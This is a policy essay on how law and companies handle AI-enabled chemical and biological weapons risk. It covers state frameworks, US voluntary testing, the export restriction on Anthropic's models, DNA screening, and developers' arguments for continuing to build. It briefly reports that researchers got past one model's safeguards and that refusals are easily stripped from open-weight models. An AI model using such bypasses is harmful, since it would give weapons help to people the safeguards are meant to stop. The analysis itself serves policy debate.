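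Legislators would struggle to write a better standard. They would have to choose a test that stays useful as models improve, and OpenAI is already considering retiring some of its own biological tests. Companies might also train their classifiers to pass the official test without making them much better at stopping real attackers. Letting a regulator update the standard would work better than fixing a number in a statute.

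In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would set minimum standards for frameworks. Another of his bills would have third parties verify that companies comply. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows that the RAISE Act's section on frameworks still had its spring wording on 24 October.

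Companies can also influence which of their promises become enforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a framework to meet legal requirements, separate from their better-known voluntary safety policies. The legal duty to follow a framework may not cover a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. California could still act if a company made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appeared.

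No public case appears to have ended in a penalty over a safety framework or CBRN risk. The closest known dispute concerned cybersecurity. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks is hard to enforce when the wording is ambiguous and the company can offer a plausible reading of it.

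### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. It covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, which officials measure with classified tests, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking.

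The government tests for biological and chemical risks through separate voluntary agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes agreements between major developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that also cover cybersecurity. The centre has since replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

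The White House finished the framework for the new reviews by early August, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes it as a test of hacking ability. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still secret in September, and neither side has to publish the results or say whether a company took part. Some secrecy is sensible for tests of dangerous abilities, but disclosing that a company took part is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

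Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord names biological and chemical threats. But companies don't have to publish the audits and face no penalty for breaking the accord, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

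### The restriction on Fable and Mythos

The government had already shown that it could act without a licensing law. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

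The public evidence indicates that the restriction concerned cybersecurity, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify flaws in software. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which refers to Mythos, an administration official said the government issued the order because another company claimed to have defeated the safeguards. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) also ties the restriction to cybersecurity. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

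Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists two grounds for the letter: a power over emerging technologies and a rule against exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. The department did not rely on biological risks, although Fable also restricts biological questions (Fortune, 2026). Nor did it rely on the risk of helping foreign weapons programmes, although it has often used similar letters to stop exports that might do so, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, so officials may have had other worries that they did not state.

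Anthropic argued that the response was disproportionate because older and weaker models could find the same flaws. Accounts of what happened before the release also conflict. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to wait, but a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence and criteria the department had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

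The legal basis is also uncertain. The department had long held that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order. S&P Global (2026) reports his warning that the department had "tools at our disposal" if companies did not use the voluntary process, so a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary it was.

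The government could try to use the same power against a model that helped people make biological weapons. But export controls would protect poorly against that danger because they restrict foreigners' access but not Americans'. They would not have stopped someone like Bruce Ivins, the American scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters. The June order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

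### Must companies report dangerous users?

American law generally does not require AI companies to report users who ask for help with weapons. Federal law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, so a duty to report a particular kind of content is possible. Legislators have not created a general equivalent for CBRN weapons.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a dangerous request does not count as one. An incident involving weapons counts only if a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm. If a user spent months seeking help with a virus and the company banned the account, the company would not have to report it under this rule. Even the 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. The EU's incident rules also focus on harm that has already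 happened or on serious security breaches.

Anthropic has accepted a wider commitment. When Lutnick lifted the June restriction, he wrote that the company had agreed to inform the government of any malicious activity, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, which gives it a strong reason to report. But the agreement doesn't bind other developers, and the public description doesn't define "malicious". A law could set a clearer threshold and specify who receives the reports.

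### Screening DNA orders

Governments can also create barriers outside AI companies. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may need to order synthetic DNA. The supplier can compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. These checks protect against attackers whatever AI model they used, including an open-weight model with no safeguards.

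American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA have been weak. A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but it did not cover purely private customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

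Voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage because they pay for checks that their competitors can skip. A legal requirement would remove much of that disadvantage within a country, though buyers could still turn to suppliers abroad.

AI models may help attackers evade screening, so regulators would need to keep checking the rules against new models. SecureBio already tests whether models can help with such evasion. Screening also does not address chemical weapons, so governments rely on separate controls on their ingredients.

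## Why do developers that warn of these weapons keep building, and do their reasons hold?

American law leaves companies largely free to decide whether to build a more capable model, so their reasons for continuing matter. Anthropic develops AI even though it believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave it to others.

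In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei set out both the danger and the case for continuing to build. He argued that the people able to release a plague seldom want to. Someone with the skill probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A model that could guide anyone through the work would break this link between skill and restraint. Amodei thought an attack was unlikely as soon as one became widely possible, but over a few years he saw a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions.

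But he also called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes three reasons he gave in November for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Together with the bet on being at the frontier, these make four arguments for continuing to build.

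| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | More capable models will speed up medicine and defences against disease. These gains outweigh the added danger. | Developers should keep building |
| Rivals | If one company stops, others will soon build equally dangerous models. | Stopping alone would prevent little harm |
| Influence | Companies at the frontier shape what rivals and governments do. A careful company there makes the others more careful. | A careful company should stay at the frontier |
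| Safeguards | Safeguards can make the risk from a dangerous model very small. The company can tell whether they do. | The company may release the model |

The argument that rivals would build more capable AI anyway cannot justify building it on its own. At most, it shows that stopping would do little good. A company that relies on it also needs one of the other arguments to show that building does some good.

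### Medicine and misuse from the same skill

When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might help people make biological weapons, it also described the models' medical uses. According to Antena 3's *OpenAI avertizează că viitoarele modele de inteligență artificială ar putea ajuta la*, a Romanian summary, the models were already helping researchers predict which drugs would succeed in trials, and OpenAI expected them to help design better vaccines. A year later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI's biggest humanitarian benefits would probably come from biomedicine, including drugs for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully.

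OpenAI's protein-design results from November 2026 are an example. A small protein that attaches to the right target can block a signal that a disease depends on. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate shapes for such proteins for five targets, one of which helps some cancers evade the immune system. OpenAI's research partner Onava tested 322 candidates in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) attached, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). More than half of the successes were for one target, and another target had only one success. In a separate test, the model redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that grip their target, and 128 of 182 designs (70%) attached.

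These results have limits, many of which OpenAI acknowledges. In the five-target experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes but relied on a specialised model for the sequences. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had higher success rates in its original study, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs first. OpenAI's models are still clearly weak at predicting a protein's complete structure.

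Some scientists also suspect that language models partly reproduce their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in Nature. OpenAI counters that GPT-6.2 proposed two very different sequences for one new shape, and that both showed signs of attaching. Even a protein that attaches well would need much more development to become a medicine.

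The same skill creates the hazard. Specialised design tools take substantial expertise to use and coordinate, as OpenAI points out, while a researcher can switch a general model to a new task by changing the prompt. That helps a cancer biologist who never learned the tools, and it would help an equally untrained person with harmful aims just as much. SecureBio included protein design tasks when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for abilities relevant to biological misuse. OpenAI's experiments involved nothing harmful, so they do not measure how much the danger grew. Benefit and hazard may well grow at different rates, but a developer can't improve this skill for medicine alone.

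A developer can, however, choose who gets to use a model. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer their less restricted biology models only to approved organisations. Drug companies and universities, which would produce most of the new medicines, are the applicants most likely to be approved. The benefits are therefore a good reason to build a model that is useful in biology, but a much weaker reason to give everyone its full biological abilities. Vetting is a burden on small laboratories, but making it faster would be a better response than opening access to everyone.

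Amodei's own account of drug approval also weakens the case against a short pause. He reports that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process unless governments reform it. If approval is the bottleneck, delaying the next model by a few months might delay few medicines, though a pause of many years would delay far more.

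The companies also hope that AI will help defend against biological attacks. Amodei is pessimistic about this, because a pathogen spreads by itself while defenders have to quickly organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He supports work on early detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines, but expects safeguards that prevent attacks to remain the main defence until technology shifts the balance towards defenders. If he is right, better models will help attackers sooner than they help defenders, and the argument that the benefits justify building them has to rest mostly on medicine.

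### What one company's restraint would achieve

"If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," Amodei wrote in January. He also thought that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

How much a company reduces risk by holding back a model depends on how long its competitors take to release one with the same dangerous ability. To use invented numbers, suppose the ability adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe once any company offers it, however many others follow. Suppose also that better defences will end the danger ten years from now. If the leading company releases its model today, the added risk totals 5 percentage points.

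| If the leading company holds back | Years of danger | Added risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals offer the same ability in six months | 9.5 | 4.75 points | 5% |
| Rivals offer it in three years | 7 | 3.5 points | 30% |
| Rivals would need six months, but there is a 20% chance that the example persuades them to wait three years | 9 on average | 4.5 points | 10% |

Even a modest chance of setting an example doubles the effect of holding back. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the smallest reduction in risk, a quarter of a percentage point, would save 2,500 lives on average. The company would have to weigh those lives against six months of lost benefits.

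Holding back could also raise the yearly risk, if the careful company's absence made its rivals less careful. A rise of just over 5% would cancel the whole gain in the six-month case, compared with 43% in the three-year case. So a company with rivals close behind needs only a little good influence to justify staying in the race, while one with a long lead needs a lot.

The example assumes that defences improve at the same pace whatever the company does. If governments prepare only after they have seen a dangerous model, holding back would mostly postpone the danger.

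Rivals seem to be close. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

But these are gaps behind a leader that keeps advancing. Followers learn from the leader's products, and some train their own models on the answers of better ones, a practice known as distillation. Amodei wants action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If followers depend on the leader in this way, they would take longer to reach an ability that the leader had never built or released. "Nearly as fast" may be true partly because companies like Anthropic keep building and releasing new abilities first.

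### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the best available test of the argument about rivals, because nobody can withdraw them or control who uses them. Steph Guerra and other RAND researchers evaluated several and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra thought many capable actors could get a strong open-weight model and remove its refusals.

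Her description allows for a gap of some months, which could matter in biology if a new closed model has just acquired a dangerous skill. Still, the finding supports the claim that one company's restraint would not keep an ability out of reach for long.

The companies best known for open-weight models publish little about these dangers, as the Future of Life Institute's index showed for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei had already discussed how readily DeepSeek generated information about bioweapons. But developers can release open-weight models and still report on the dangers. Before OpenAI released its own in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology, and reported that even this version fell short of its High threshold.

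A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. Evo 2 is an AI model trained on genetic code instead of text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data, and it then performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*. Researchers could still use it to help design working viruses that infect only bacteria. Once people can download a model, this protection should hold up better than a trained refusal, because a user would have to add the missing knowledge rather than just remove the refusal. It would be harder to achieve in a chatbot trained on much of the internet.

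The evidence on open-weight models strengthens the rival argument but weakens the safeguards argument, because it means that Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters protect the public mainly while their models are ahead of open-weight ones.

### Leading by example

Anthropic claims both that it would be pointless to stop and that its presence makes other companies behave better, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice.

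Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced other developers and lawmakers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic supported the laws that California and New York later passed. But governments were also pressing for frameworks at the time, so nobody can say how many companies would have written one anyway. Anthropic's influence can also lead other developers to weaken their commitments, as GovAI feared when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

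A harder objection comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build ever more powerful AI, Anthropic also induces its rivals to race. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers the company's idea of "the top" still woefully inadequate. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

Anthropic says it keeps building because a company that falls behind loses its influence and can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. That is a good reason not to fall years behind, but a much weaker reason to push the frontier forward, because a company a few months behind the leader would still have nearly the best models to study and could still hire people who care about safety.

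### Who decides that the safeguards are enough?

The safeguards argument concerns weapons most directly. Amodei accepts that people can find ways past any model's training, but says that Anthropic's classifiers have generally held up well, even against sophisticated attacks.

The weak premise is that the company can tell when its safeguards are good enough. No developer has given a number for the largest risk it would accept, and each judges its own safeguards while standing to earn a great deal from releasing its models. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he is confident he would notice if it couldn't. Amodei concedes that nothing obliges a company to keep its classifiers.

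Anthropic's best defense of its decision to keep building is its conduct. In November it announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Freedom Bunker reports that it also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

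A company that thought only of revenue would not have done this. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when it ends. The hold on releases bears more directly on CBRN risk than the training delay does, because Anthropic's safeguards had already fallen short in detecting misuse by banned users who returned.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so powerful that they are dangerous. In June, Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Observer notes that the company has used its strict safety standards to distinguish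 itself from rivals.

Others suspect that developers issue these warnings to get favourable regulation. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford to comply with rules more easily than newcomers can. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that incumbents would get to write the rules aimed at frontier companies and would shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

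These incentives are real and are a reason to want outside evidence, but they don't explain everything the companies have done. Classifiers reduce Anthropic's profit margins, and for months the company turned almost every biologist away from its best public model, which made it harder to market as a tool for science. The suspicion about regulation is also weaker where the rules exempt small companies, as the California and New York laws do. It is stronger for proposals that would let officials block a model, since a large company can better withstand the delay.

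A warning can be true even if the company that issues it profits from it. Researchers who don't sell models, including Guerra, share much of the concern.

Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. The Blaze notes that in 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam, and that GPT-2 now looks primitive. We can infer little about virology from a false alarm about spam, but the episode does support the demand for evidence.

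Amodei answers several objections from sceptics in his January essay. Some expect suppliers of synthetic DNA to stop an attacker, but he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that included the sequence of the 1918 flu. Others say that models only repeat theory, and he replies that by mid-2025 models were perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

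That estimate is questionable. It resembles the ratio of scores in Anthropic's 2025 trial of written attack plans, which did not measure anyone's chance of carrying one out. Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear gain for beginners, though it could not rule out a doubling.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people who set out to kill strangers may want a biological weapon, even if a model made it possible. Most such killers are disturbed and impatient, and a biological weapon takes months of work, may infect its maker and can't easily target particular people. He replies that motives change, that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", and that terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have prepared patiently.

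Amodei's reply shows that the risk is not zero, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The size matters for deciding what to give up to reduce the risk, and both he and the sceptics are reasoning about it from a handful of historical cases.

### Slowing down together

If rivals keep a company from stopping, the obvious remedy is for them all to slow down together. A report that Fudan University summarises concluded that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified one across several countries. By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry agreed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among American developers that the pace of development may soon require a slowdown, but that no company can realistically slow down alone.

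In late July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories, who wanted the US government to help build the tools a slowdown would need. According to *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026), critics called the statement naive about China and objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The second criticism misses the point, because a company may sincerely want to stop, but only if the others do too.

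The statement alone would do little to change CBRN risk. A slower pace would delay the next increase in models' biological ability but would not remove any existing model. How much the delay helped would depend on whether governments used the time to screen DNA orders and prepare vaccines.

Amodei's proposals are more specific. In June he called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and for government power to block a release. In September he added that companies should let independent evaluators work inside them, that those in democracies should agree on common standards, and that governments should then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development.

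The plan Amodei published on 30 November outlines legislation that covers much of this. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Regulators could block a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for its own models, with an exemption for safety work.

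The waiting period mainly addresses the danger that AI development escapes human control, and would affect weapons risk only by slowing progress. The blocking power would matter much more, because someone other than the developer would decide whether protections against biological misuse were adequate. Evaluators inside a company could also check facts that outsiders can't, such as whether OpenAI lowered GPT-5's biological risk rating in 2025. Risk assessments before internal use would close the gap Anthropic's own policy leaves for weapons risks from internal models.

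Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that it would constrain companies much. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules but revealed little, and he says that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised. Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Representative Ro Khanna demanded a ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Such a ban might not reduce CBRN risk much, since a model could give dangerous help with a virus long before it surpassed people at everything else.

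OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a poor measure of weapons risk because virology is a tiny share of all text, so two models could have nearly the same perplexity even if one knew a great deal about virology and the other almost nothing. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected more generally that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it.

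Competition law is an obstacle to any agreement between the companies. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal pact between competitors. Lawyers have begun to advise on the problem, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). An agreement to hold back products carries the most legal risk, because it limits what customers can buy. Companies would probably run less risk by warning each other about users who seek biological weapons, or by adopting the same test for dangerous knowledge. A law that bound every developer would remove the need for an agreement between them.

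American law would not bind developers in China, whose open-weight models people can download anywhere. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but in January he singled out biological weapons as one narrow area where it might work, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. Countries might agree to test open-weight models for dangerous biological capabilities before release, even if they cannot agree on how fast to build AI.
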